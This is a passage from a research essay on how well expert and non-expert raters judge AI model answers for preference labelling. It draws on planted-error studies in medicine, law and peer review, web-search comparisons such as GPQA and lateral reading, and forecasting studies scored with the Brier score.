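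In the same report, 76% of the untrained reviewers recommended rejecting that paper, although they had found fewer than a quarter of its major errors. This is encouraging for buyers of preference labels, because a reviewer needs to find only one fatal flaw to reach the right verdict, and a preference label is also a verdict. Raters might therefore correctly prefer a sound answer to one with nine errors, even if they miss most of the errors. This doesn't help when an answer contains only one error, as in the methotrexate example. The trial also included no sound papers for comparison, so some of the 76% may have been inclined to reject any paper they received.

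### Contracts and invoices

The evidence from law is weaker. The two studies that come closest to a planted-error test didn't plant errors, and they scored people against the consensus of other legal staff. Both were carried out by researchers at Onit, a legal-technology company with an interest in showing that AI can do legal work, and in both papers the researchers announce a "seismic shift".

In *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers*, Martin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2024) had reviewers check ten procurement contracts against a list of standards. Reviewers had to decide whether each contract met each standard and point to the relevant clause. The researchers scored junior lawyers, outsourced legal staff and several models against the majority view of a group of senior lawyers.

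They used the F-score, which combines precision (the share of reported issues that are in the key) with recall (the share of the key's issues that a reviewer reported):

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Reviewer | F-score for deciding | F-score for locating | Minutes per contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsourced staff | 0.87 | 0.77 | 201 |
| Junior lawyers | 0.86 | 0.67 | 56 |
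| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 0.87 | 0.69 | 5 |

The outsourced staff matched the junior lawyers at deciding whether a contract met the standards and were better at locating the clauses, but they took more than three times as long. They also agreed with one another perfectly, which is surprising for a task like this and may mean they did not work independently.

The senior lawyers, whose votes made up the answer key, agreed with one another least. They scored 0.72 on Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency on which 1 is perfect, while the junior lawyers scored 0.77. Alpha also depends on group size, so this small difference is weak evidence that the senior lawyers were less consistent. But where the senior lawyers were divided, a junior lawyer may have lost marks for siding with a reasonable minority.

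The second study, *Better Bill GPT* (Whitehouse, Lincoln and colleagues, 2025), used 50 law firm invoices, some real and some made up. Reviewers checked 492 line items against billing guidelines, flagged those that broke a rule and decided whether to approve or dispute each invoice. This time the answer key came from nine experienced invoice reviewers, including billing specialists, corporate legal department staff, and current and former lawyers.

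| Reviewer | Correct invoice decisions | F-score on line items | Seconds per invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced lawyers | 72% | 0.43 | 195 |
| Early-career lawyers | 70% | 0.40 | 258 |
| Experienced non-lawyers | 68% | 0.37 | 317 |
| Six models | 82–92% | 0.52–0.81 | 4–21 |

The made-up invoices could have served as a planted-error test, since whoever makes up an invoice can record which rules it breaks. But the researchers took the panel's consensus as the correct answer for all 50, so a low score means disagreement with the panel, which isn't necessarily a mistake.

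The panel was also less united than its alpha of 0.87 for invoice decisions suggests. Alpha rises with the number of raters, and if k raters have an alpha of α, the average correlation between any two of them is roughly

r = α / (k − (k − 1)α)

For nine people, this comes to about 0.42 for invoice decisions and about 0.35 for line items, the latter from an alpha of 0.83. Two panel members would often have disagreed with each other, so it isn't surprising that outside reviewers often disagreed with the majority. When panel members disputed a line item, they also agreed only modestly on the reason (0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

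The models agreed with the consensus more often than any group of people did. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest that people forget rules and tire over a long batch, that the plain-English guidelines were ambiguous, and that reviewers lacked the background they would normally have about a case. The researchers also refined the prompts repeatedly to improve the models' accuracy, while the human reviewers had only one attempt.

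Legal studies without an answer key provide even less evidence about accuracy. In *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India*, Hemrajani (2025) asked 50 law students to rate the accuracy and other qualities of work by five models and a junior lawyer. They rated the lawyer's case summary slightly below every model's. They may have been right, but the study's design provided no way to check whether they had overlooked errors in the models' summaries.

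### Effort or knowledge

One could object that all these results show a lack of effort, and that the same experts would do much better with more time and better pay. A primary care physician who overlooks diabetic ketoacidosis in a draft, for example, almost certainly knows what it is. If the problem is effort, a developer should slow its raters down and pay them more, whereas a lack of knowledge would call for different raters.

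Several findings support this reply. In the Pakistan trial, the researchers meant to plant errors that trained doctors could identify, according to the trial registration reproduced in Veeva's *Automation bias in physician LLM diagnostic reasoning*. Biro and colleagues suspect that their physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine, and 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance. DeepFact's experts accepted nearly all of the recorded answers once someone had explained the errors, so they could at least recognise most of the mistakes they had missed.

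Haste is less likely to explain the BMJ results. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that reviewers spent an average of 117 minutes on a paper with training and 109 without. They were unpaid, but they knew they were in a study and had three weeks to respond. Training helped them find more errors without significantly changing the time they took, which suggests that knowing what to look for mattered as well as effort. But the error count also depended on what they wrote down, and some may have stopped listing errors once they had enough to justify rejection.

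In the earlier BMJ experiment, knowing about the study seems to have made little difference to how many weaknesses participants found. One group didn't know it was being studied. Its results were pooled with those of a group that knew but was otherwise treated the same, and together they found 1.9 weaknesses on average. The other three groups, all of which knew, averaged between 1.7 and 2.1. If knowing had a large effect, the pooled figure would probably have differed more from the others.

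Time pressure is the least certain explanation, because none of these experiments randomly assigned experts different amounts of time. The outsourced contract reviewers took longer than the junior lawyers and did slightly better, but the slowest group of invoice reviewers did worst. Each invoice had about ten line items, and the experienced lawyers spent around 20 seconds on each item, while the non-lawyers spent around 32.

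Trust in AI explains part of the problem in medicine, since accuracy fell in both the trial in Pakistan and the mammogram experiment when researchers changed the AI advice. It can't explain why BMJ reviewers missed about 70% of the major errors in papers that had nothing to do with AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to check, so trust and difficulty may also reinforce each other.

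A researcher can separate effort from knowledge by questioning raters again about the errors they missed:

1. Tell the rater that one of the answers may contain a serious factual error, and allow as much time as they want to look for it.
2. If they still don't find it, point to the sentence and ask whether it is correct.

A rater who finds the error after the warning had the knowledge but wasn't looking hard enough. A rater who recognises it only when someone points to it can judge the claim but didn't know where to look, as seems to have been true of many of DeepFact's experts. If a rater still thinks the sentence is correct after someone points to it, either the rater lacks the knowledge or the answer key is wrong. The researcher should give the same warning about some pairs without errors, because a warning also encourages people to report errors that aren't there.

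### Seniority and the missing non-experts

Seniority helped the radiologists a great deal when the suggestion was wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists go along with wrong AI output more often. But in the study by Pape and colleagues, senior doctors did worse than residents on the first treatment for anaphylaxis. Experience may help people resist a wrong suggestion from outside, but may not help them correct a mistaken habit they share with colleagues.

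In the invoice study, the ranking of the groups depended on the question. Whitehouse and colleagues asked reviewers whether each invoice broke the guidelines, and then whether they would dispute it in practice, given such considerations as the relationship with the client. Averaging the published scores of the 11 individual reviewers gives these rates of agreement with the key:

| Reviewer | Under the guidelines | In practice |
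|---|---|---|
| 4 experienced lawyers | 76% | 71% |
| 4 early-career lawyers | 71% | 82% |
| 3 experienced non-lawyers | 68% | 82% |

The experienced lawyers ranked first on the rule-based question and last on the practical one, but neither ranking is reliable with so few people. Under the guidelines, one non-lawyer agreed with the key on 48% of invoices and another on 85%, a far wider gap than any between the groups. The experienced lawyers made only about 80 decisions and the non-lawyers about 60. Reliably detecting a difference between 72% and 68% would take roughly 2,000 independent decisions from each group.

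Even a reliable difference would not have measured the advantage of experts over non-experts, because the non-lawyers were also experts on this task, though they had no law degree. They had at least three years of direct experience with invoice compliance, which Whitehouse and colleagues treat as equivalent to a lawyer's five years in practice. The outsourced contract reviewers also did legal work for a living.

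The other studies had no non-expert group either. Biro and colleagues tested only physicians, as did the trial in Pakistan, and the mammogram experiment compared radiologists with other radiologists. Schroter and colleagues tested existing BMJ reviewers. These studies show that experts miss many errors, but they don't show whether a graduate with web access would have found more or fewer of the nine errors in a BMJ paper than the reviewers did.

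## Comparing experts with skilled non-experts who can search the web

The BMJ trial had no group of graduates with web access, but other researchers have compared specialists with skilled non-experts who could search online. The specialists did far better on graduate-level science questions. Groups of lay people came close to professional fact-checkers in judging news headlines, and fact-checkers with no special training in a website's subject judged it better than history professors did.

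### How to run the comparison

The researcher first has to decide how skilled the non-experts should be. The non-experts in GPQA, the science exam mentioned earlier, were specialists in other fields, so a physicist might answer a chemistry question. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave hard biology questions to ten people whose subjects included English, film and psychology. A performance gap between biologists and film graduates reflects general scientific training as well as knowledge of biology.

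Non-experts usually get more time than experts because they have to learn the subject as they go. In GPQA, non-experts spent more than 30 minutes per question on average. Zhang and colleagues allowed theirs up to 90 minutes on most of the multiple-choice questions and collected a best guess every half hour. The scores of people who had only the web barely changed from one guess to the next, so a longer limit probably wouldn't have helped them much.

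Web access also lets people find the test itself. A few participants in this study came across questions from two public exams, posted online in full. Researchers should search for every item beforehand and drop any whose answer turns up.

Barring AI tools has become harder now that search engines put an AI summary above the results. Zhang and colleagues told the web-only group to use Google's "Web" tab, which omits the summary. They logged all use of the models on their own platform but could not rule out use elsewhere. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, imposed stricter controls in a supervised laboratory. They supplied the laptops, blocked language models on the device and the network, and blocked email and messaging so that participants could not ask friends for help. In an exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in the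 web-only group still reported occasional AI use, but excluding them changed none of the conclusions. Researchers have much less control over online workers. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, the researchers disabled copying and pasting and screened for bots, but a worker can still photograph the screen with a phone.

A few undetected chatbot users among the non-experts can make the gap between experts and non-experts look much smaller than it is. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, non-experts scored 5.1% on a virology test with the web alone and 27.7% with language models, while experts using the web scored 22.2%. If a quarter of the web-only answers had secretly come from people using models, that group's score would have risen to about 11%, and the experts' lead would have shrunk by a third.

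Pay affects both effort and cheating. GPQA's organisers offered non-experts large bonuses for correct answers, so laziness is unlikely to explain their low scores. But bonuses also reward anyone who consults a forbidden chatbot. Zhang and colleagues paid a flat $28 an hour and argue that this left people little reason to cheat. The flat rate also gave them less reason to persist with a hard question. Combining bonuses with supervision would probably work best.

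### Multi-step scientific reasoning

GPQA (Rein et al., 2023) is the best-known case of a large gap between experts and non-experts. Specialists wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, then other specialists in the same field and non-experts with web access tried to answer them. Rein et al. reported that experts scored 65% and non-experts 34%, compared with 25% for guessing.

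The gap between experts and non-experts would be smaller on pairs of answers than on four-option questions. If people either know an answer or guess blindly, the experts knew about 53% of the answers and the non-experts 12%. With two options, the same people would score about 77% and 56%, so the gap would shrink from 31 points to 21.

Many accounts give the experts' score as 74%. GPQA reports a review of the experts' wrong answers, which found that in a quarter of them the expert had afterwards described making a mistake. Counting those answers as correct adds about 9 points to the original score of 65%. The adjustment is a reasonable way to estimate how many questions have a defensible answer, but it is a poor way to measure the experts' advantage, because the non-experts' 34% has no such adjustment and a preference label records what the rater chose, including mistakes the rater would later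 admit.

The 31-point gap also comes from an unusual kind of question. GPQA's questions were designed to be hard to answer by searching, hence "Google-proof" in the paper's full title. By contrast, a patient who asks how often to take methotrexate can find the answer on the regulator's website. The result therefore shows that half an hour of searching barely helps skilled non-experts on some questions, but not how common such questions are among those specialists judge for a developer.

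Later filtering made the selection stronger. The 65% covers every question the team collected, but most developers now use a subset called Diamond, which keeps only questions that both experts answered correctly, or that one answered correctly while the other made a demonstrable mistake. Comparing the two groups' original answers on this subset would be unfair, because the team removed most of the questions the experts got wrong.

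GPQA's lead author has discussed how many of its questions may be faulty. If every disagreement between an expert and the question's writer meant that the question was bad, 35% of the original collection would be bad. Excluding cases where the expert acknowledged a mistake lowers this to 26%, which is still an upper estimate because experts also make mistakes they don't notice. By the same reasoning, between 74% and 100% of the questions in Diamond are sound. The author guesses that the share is near the top of that range but says he has no measurement to support this.

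Faulty questions probably didn't create the gap between experts and non-experts. If 26% of the questions were faulty and both groups did equally well on those, the whole gap would come from the other 74%, where it would be about 42 points. Faulty questions would exaggerate the gap only if experts tended to share the question writers' mistakes, which the author thinks can happen when a question rests on a common misconception.

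Experts could work out the intended answer to one physics question despite its errors. The question asked for the "Kraus operators" of a quantum state, but these operators describe a process that acts on a state. One of the coefficients was also wrong. One expert pointed out the bad wording, while another agreed with the recorded answer and noted that a solver could reach it by ruling out the options that broke basic conditions. A non-expert who looked up the term would more likely have been confused. Some of the experts' lead on such questions comes from inferring what the writer meant, which is a real skill but a different one from spotting errors.

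### Practical laboratory knowledge

The gap also appears large when questions draw on hands-on lab experience. Zhang and colleagues used two tests on troubleshooting experiments. Both groups could search the web but not use language models.

| Test | Experts | Web-only non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.2% | 5.1% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31.0% | 10.4% |

The scoring exaggerates the gap between the groups. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and an answer counts only if the person marks exactly the right ones. If a question has five statements and a person judges each independently, a score of 22.2% corresponds to being right about 74% of the time on each statement, and 5.1% corresponds to 55%, barely better than chance. The fourfold lead on whole questions is then a 19-point lead on single judgments, which are closer to what a preference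 label requires.

The comparison was uneven. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which should have lowered their scores. However, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions that the experts on the pathogen test answered sets of questions tailored to their own areas, so the two groups did not face identical questions. The exact figures are also uncertain because there were only ten non-experts, with two on each question. But the experts' advantage is unlikely to be an accident of the design, because the non-experts had at least three times as long and still did little better than guessing on virology.

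The non-experts were also bad at knowing when their searches had succeeded. Across all the tests, web-only participants who said they were 100% confident scored about 35%. These results suggest that if a developer tried to save money by letting non-experts label whatever they felt sure about and sending the rest to specialists, many wrong labels would never reach a specialist.

People may not be able to do laboratory work after only reading about it. Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices access to a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions and set them tasks that model the production of a virus. Of the 76 who had only the web to help them, 42 (55%) succeeded at growing cells, but 5 (6.6%) finished all three core tasks. Participants named YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because videos show the physical technique.

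This trial had no expert group, so it doesn't show how large the gap is between experts and skilled non-experts. Doing a task also differs from judging a description of it. Someone who keeps contaminating their own cell cultures might still notice that one of two model-written protocols leaves out the sterilising step. The troubleshooting tests are better evidence about raters because they involve judging statements.

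### Judging a source

Subject training can matter less than search skill when the task is to decide whether a website is trustworthy. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians with PhDs and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate live websites and search for information. They scored the quality of each person's conclusions.

| Task | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
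|---|---|---|---|
| Assess a splinter group's website (0–2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Assess the main paediatric body's website (0–2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Assess a minimum-wage website (0–4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Find who paid for a lawsuit (0–4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

The first two rows come from a task that closely resembles preference labelling. Participants had ten minutes to compare articles about bullying from two organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians is a group of at most 500 that broke away over adoption by same-sex couples. Every fact-checker judged the Academy more reliable. Half of the historians wouldn't clearly choose either one, and 60% of the students chose the College.

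The fact-checkers succeeded by consulting other sites. They spent an average of 32 seconds on the College's article before leaving it to find out who was behind it. The historians who left took nearly three times as long, and many stayed to study the article itself. Seven of the ten historians commented on its references, and several treated them as a reason to trust it. An expert rater could make the same mistake by trusting a model's answer because it cites respectable journals.

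All ten fact-checkers discovered that a public relations firm working for the restaurant and hotel industries was behind the minimum-wage site, as did six historians and 40% of the students. One historian searched for the site's name without quotation marks, got a page of results from the organisation she was investigating, and gave up.

The fact-checkers were the specialists in this task, so the result does not show amateurs beating experts. They assess websites for a living, and the scoring rewarded their usual methods. The historians were judging pages about paediatrics and wages, and Wineburg and McGrew tested no paediatricians or economists. Two historians also searched much as the fact-checkers did. But historians are trained to ask who wrote a document and why, and most of those tested did not do this on the web, so a doctorate is weak evidence that someone can check a model's sources.

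### Looking up a fact

The lawsuit task was a plain search for a fact. Participants read a news story about nine school pupils who had sued California over teacher tenure, then had five minutes to find out who had paid the pupils' legal bill. Students took an average of 1 minute 42 seconds, historians 2 minutes 1 second and fact-checkers 2 minutes 8 seconds.

The historians' and students' scores were almost identical. The fact-checkers scored higher, but the scale gave points for using a reputable source and confirming the answer elsewhere as well as for finding the right name, so they may not have found the name more often. One historian never found it. He went straight to the original court document, as his training had taught him, and spent nearly three minutes on it, but it didn't mention the backer.

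This is weak evidence, since the study had no specialist in education law. It does fit the common-sense view that expertise adds little when a rater knows which fact to look up and can find it easily. The methotrexate schedule is such a fact once a rater thinks to check it. But in an answer with 30 statements, a pharmacist may see at once that "every day" needs checking, whereas a graduate has to check every statement or happen to pick the right one.

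### News headlines and crowds

A group of lay people can come close to professionals even without searching. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) compared the two groups on 207 news articles that Facebook's systems had selected for fact-checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article. The 1,128 lay people, Americans recruited on Mechanical Turk, each saw only the headline and first sentences of 20 articles and spent about 36 seconds per article.

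The fact-checkers' accuracy ratings had an average correlation of 0.62 with one another. When lay raters could see the publisher's name, the average rating from eight of them had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, which was not significantly different from 0.62. With 22 lay raters, the correlation was 0.66, which was significantly higher than 0.62.

The comparison is somewhat generous to the crowd. The 0.62 comes from setting one fact-checker against another, whereas the crowd's figure comes from setting it against the average of three, which contains less noise. If r is the correlation between any two fact-checkers and their ratings vary equally, a fourth fact-checker's correlation with the average of three would be

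r / √((1 + 2r)/3)

With r = 0.62, this is about 0.72. Compared like for like, the crowd of 22 comes close to one professional but does not surpass them.

Allen and colleagues also report a pairwise result, which is easier to compare with preference labels. Given one article that most of the fact-checkers called true and one that they didn't, a crowd of 26 that could see the publishers' names rated the true article higher 86% of the time. The crowd did better on articles where the fact-checkers were unanimous than on those where they were split. Individual lay raters often got headlines wrong, so the result supports hiring a crowd but gives little support for hiring one non-expert. A crowd of ten cost about $0.90 per article.

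Two things limit how far this result applies to specialist work. The answer key was the fact-checkers' opinion, so the crowd could not have scored as more accurate than the fact-checkers. The crowd also already had some of the knowledge it needed, as in Snow and colleagues' headline task, but few lay people would have such knowledge for a question about quantum states.

### When searching makes people less accurate

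Web access doesn't reliably help non-experts. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, ran five experiments in which people judged recent news articles. Professional fact-checkers supplied the correct labels. In the first experiment, encouraging people to search raised the share who believed a false article by 5.7 percentage points, a relative increase of about a fifth.

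In the second study, people judged an article, searched, then judged it again. Of those who had correctly called a false article false or misleading, 17.6% changed their answer to true. Of those who had wrongly called it true, only 5.8% corrected themselves. The effect was about as large when other people judged the same articles three to six months later, by which time more corrections could have appeared.

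In the fifth experiment, Aslett and colleagues recorded the Google results people saw. The harm was concentrated among those who got low-quality results. Publishers of false stories often copy one another and use distinctive phrases, so someone who searches for such a phrase may find several sites that seem to confirm the story. A rater who checks a popular health myth in a model's answer could be misled in the same way.

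Searching had a more encouraging effect in *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, where the 104 participants found misleading videos less credible afterward and their average rating of the content fell from 2.2 to 1.9. In an experiment on COVID-19 articles, Aslett and colleagues found that searching increased belief in false ones, so the topic doesn't explain the different result. The viewers may instead have distrusted the videos from the start.

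In *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians*, Levine and Mehrotra (2021) asked 5,000 American adults to judge medical cases before and after an internet search. Searching slightly improved their diagnoses but made no difference to how well they judged the urgency of care. This fits the pattern in the other studies. A search can find a disease that matches the symptoms, but deciding whether a patient can wait for care requires weighing several facts together.

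None of these people were chosen for their research skills, so the harm may be smaller among skilled non-experts. A researcher can test this by having them label each item before and after searching, then counting how many labels change from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. The final score alone would not reveal the harm if searching corrected as many labels as it spoiled.

### Search skill and subject knowledge

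In *Domain-specific Information Retrieval*, Verberne, Piroi and Hanbury (2026) treat subject knowledge and search skill as separate kinds of expertise. A doctor who looks up the law on flying a camera drone is not an expert in the law, and probably not in searching either. An information specialist who gathers every study of a treatment may be an expert at searching without being able to treat patients.

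Subject expertise and search expertise make each other more useful. *Demographically-Inspired Query Variants Using an LLM* (Alaofi, Ferro and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier research on this. White and colleagues found that experts wrote longer queries and were 50% more likely to use technical terms. Monchaux and colleagues found that psychology experts were better than novices at finding correct answers, especially in complex searches, mainly because they kept rewording their queries in the language of the field. A non-expert who doesn't know the term "folate antagonist" can't search for it. Experts therefore keep an advantage when both groups have the same browser, and may gain more from it than non-experts do.

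Knowing a subject also helps people notice what needs checking. Wineburg and McGrew cite an experiment by Lucassen and Schraagen in which people who knew more about car engines were better at detecting errors in Wikipedia. The experts were members of an enthusiasts' forum, so people can have this useful knowledge without a credential.

Experts' advantage may not extend far beyond their own specialty. In *ChemExplain* (2026), eight chemists answered the same 600 chemistry questions without seeing the source papers. They averaged 73.3%, but one scored 94.1% on questions in his own domain. The eight mostly made different mistakes, though, and their most common answer matched the answer key on 99.7% of questions.

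A researcher can separate the two kinds of expertise by giving each group half of the items with web access and half without. Suppose experts score 80% without the web and 84% with it, while non-experts score 55% and 72%. Web access cuts the gap from 25 points to 12, so a developer could consider training non-experts to search better. If experts instead scored 80% and 90%, and non-experts 55% and 57%, search training would be unlikely to make up for the missing knowledge.

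### The missing test on pairs of model answers

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have had both experts and non-experts with web search label the same pairs of model answers with a known correct choice, though one may exist outside the preprint literature. Researchers who study specialist labels tend to leave non-experts out. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025), for example, takes the experts' labels as ground truth and omits crowd workers because they might not label specialist material well. That is reasonable in a study of models, but it assumes that experts label better than non-experts, which is what developers need to have measured.

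Existing results can't supply the missing figure, because they come from exam questions, which specify what the searcher needs to find out. With a pair of long answers, the judge has to work out what to check, which should favour experts. But where the two answers contradict each other, a non-expert can see what to look up, and one good search may settle it. Either effect could be larger. A test could measure both by using some pairs in which the sound answer contradicts the error and others in which it never mentions the point. If non-experts do about as well as experts on the first kind but worse on the second, a developer could send only the second kind to specialists.

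## Scoring expert judgments against outcomes that arrive later

In all the tests so far, somebody already knew the answer. Experts could therefore share a mistake with whoever wrote the answer key, and non-experts could find the answer online. A researcher can avoid both problems by asking about something that hasn't happened yet.

Suppose a drug company will publish the results of a trial in six months, and a user asks a model whether the drug will work. Answer A predicts that the trial will meet its main goal, and answer B predicts that it won't. If a rater prefers A for its prediction, the results will show whether the rater was right, whatever other specialists believe.

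### From a recorded judgment to a score

1. Record each rater's choice before anyone knows the result, and ask for a probability as well.
2. Write down which event will count, by what date, and which source will settle it.
3. Keep the judgments from anyone who could influence the result.
4. Wait, then have someone who hasn't seen the judgments apply the rule.
5. Score experts and non-experts on the same questions, along with a simple baseline such as "nothing will change" or "the recent trend will continue".

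The second step prevents arguments later. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) points out that "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90%, and that forecasters whose predictions seem to have failed tend to argue that the event nearly happened or still will. LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*, lists seven such defences, including bad luck and having erred on the safe side. An expert who said only that the drug would "probably work" could later claim to have been right by pointing to a benefit in younger patients. That claim is harder to make if the prediction was "a statistically significant result on the main measure in the trial registry, published by 30 June".

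The baseline matters because experts can beat non-experts and still do worse than a rule that takes no knowledge to apply.

### The Brier score

The usual way to score a stated probability is the Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasts. It is the squared gap between the probability, p, and the outcome, o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (p − o)²

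Lower is better. Suppose an expert gives the drug trial a 90% chance of success and a non-expert gives it 70%.

| Forecaster | Stated probability | Score if the trial succeeds | Score if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Non-expert | 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Someone who always says 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The expert scores 0.08 better than the non-expert if the trial succeeds and 0.32 worse if it fails. Over many such forecasts, the expert has the better average only if more than 80% of the trials succeed. If 70% succeed, the expert averages 0.25, no better than someone who always says 50%, and the non-expert does better, averaging 0.21.

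Squaring the gap means that experts get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If someone believes an event has probability q and states p, their expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q. Statisticians call such a rule proper. The unsquared gap is not proper, because someone who believed the chance was 70% would do best by saying 100%.

A preference label leaves out most of this information. The expert and the non-expert both think success is more likely than failure, so both prefer answer A, and their labels are either both right or both wrong. The expert's confidence affects the Brier score but not the label.

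### Political experts and forecasting tournaments

The best-known test of expert predictions against outcomes appears in a 2005 book by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. He collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 specialists on subjects such as the stability of multi-ethnic states and the growth of emerging markets. Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that the project ran for almost 20 years so that Tetlock could see how the predictions turned out. For each question, participants divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election.

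The experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years' experience, but their forecasts were barely more accurate than giving each outcome a one-in-three chance. They did beat Berkeley undergraduates. Neither years of experience nor working in the relevant field made them more accurate. According to LeCompte, they did about as well as educated professionals from outside the field but were more inclined to predict change. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that simple rules extending the recent past did better than the experts, and that more sophisticated statistical models did much better.

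People often overstate this study by citing it as proof that expertise is worthless. The economist Bryan Caplan objects that the questions were hard and that the answer options made random guesses more likely to be right. Someone who didn't know what a normal growth rate was could still get a third of the growth questions right, because Tetlock had supplied sensible ranges. Tetlock and colleagues also note that the experts took part anonymously and had no competition to win, so the study measured their typical effort rather than their best. Tetlock says in 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret* that using the book to justify ignoring experts on Brexit was a "somewhat dangerous misreading".

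A later tournament did give people a reason to try hard. From 2011 to 2013, a US intelligence research agency had five research programmes compete to forecast more than 200 events, from oil prices to clashes in the East China Sea, and scored them with cumulative Brier scores. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won. Its best method of combining forecasts was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. That percentage is hard to judge by itself, since someone who always bets against sudden change will often be right. But the method also beat the simple average of untrained forecasters working alone by 60%.

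Each year the project moved its most accurate 2% of forecasters into elite teams and called them superforecasters. They did not fall back to average the next year, although some of the experts the project consulted had expected them to. This is good evidence that their lead was mostly skill, because a lead based on luck would not last. If 1,000 people answered 20 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, about 2% would get at least 15 right, but that group would average only ten on 20 new questions the next year. Anyone who singles out accurate raters needs to test them again on new questions.

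### Experts and superforecasters on AI and other risks

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute compared superforecasters with subject specialists by asking 169 people from the two groups 172 questions about threats such as AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for the first 38 questions with known outcomes.

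Specialists forecasting in their own field and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants in the tournament was only 0.18 standard deviations and wasn't statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Individual specialists and superforecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen.

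Both groups badly underestimated progress in AI. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025:

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
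| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If we treat these as yes-or-no forecasts, the specialists' average Brier score is about 0.58 and the superforecasters' is about 0.82. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25.

The specialists did worse on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The specialists also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual amount was 0.01 million. In all six cases the specialists expected faster progress, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. LeCompte reports a similar leaning among Tetlock's experts. A researcher who had asked only about AI might have credited the specialists with better judgment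 when they were just more optimistic about technology. The four AI outcomes also depend heavily on the speed of AI progress, so they provide much less evidence than four unrelated questions would.

### When experts predict the numbers better but not the order

Experiments suit outcome tests because a researcher can collect forecasts and have results within weeks. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked academics, students and online workers to forecast how hard people would work at a dull task, pressing two keys in turn, under 15 incentives. Some incentives paid people per unit of work and others were psychological.

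As a group, the academics forecast the amount of effort more accurately than the non-experts, but they were no better at ranking the incentives by effectiveness. An academic's citations, rank, field and experience with similar experiments were unrelated to accuracy. The academics' average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual ones.

It may seem odd that someone can predict the numbers better without predicting the order better. To see how this can happen, write a rater's forecast for option A as

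F(A) = T(A) + b + e(A)

where T is the true result, b is an error that the rater makes on every option, and e is an error specific to this one. The difference between the forecasts for two options is

F(A) − F(B) = [T(A) − T(B)] + [e(A) − e(B)]

The common error, b, has disappeared. It makes every forecast worse but has no effect on which option the rater puts first.

Suppose one reminder letter raises the vaccination rate by 5 percentage points and another raises it by 10. An expert knows that letters usually have small effects and doesn't systematically overestimate or underestimate them. A non-expert expects large effects and overestimates both by 20 points on average. Both people also make separate random errors for each letter, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The expert's forecasts miss by about 4 points on average and the non-expert's by about 20, yet each picks the better letter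 76% of the time.

A preference label records only the order in which an expert ranks the options. If experts' knowledge is mostly about how large effects tend to be, it will show up in their numerical forecasts but not in their labels. This could explain what DellaVigna and Pope found, and there is evidence that forecasters share errors about effect size. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) examined forecasts for 100 projects. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast was a good guide to which effects would be larger. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, expertise in the relevant field didn't help, and more confident forecasters were less accurate.

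The argument doesn't apply to every kind of error. A pharmacist who knows that daily methotrexate is dangerous corrects a mistake specific to one answer, and that correction changes the order of the answers.

### Choosing the better of two research ideas

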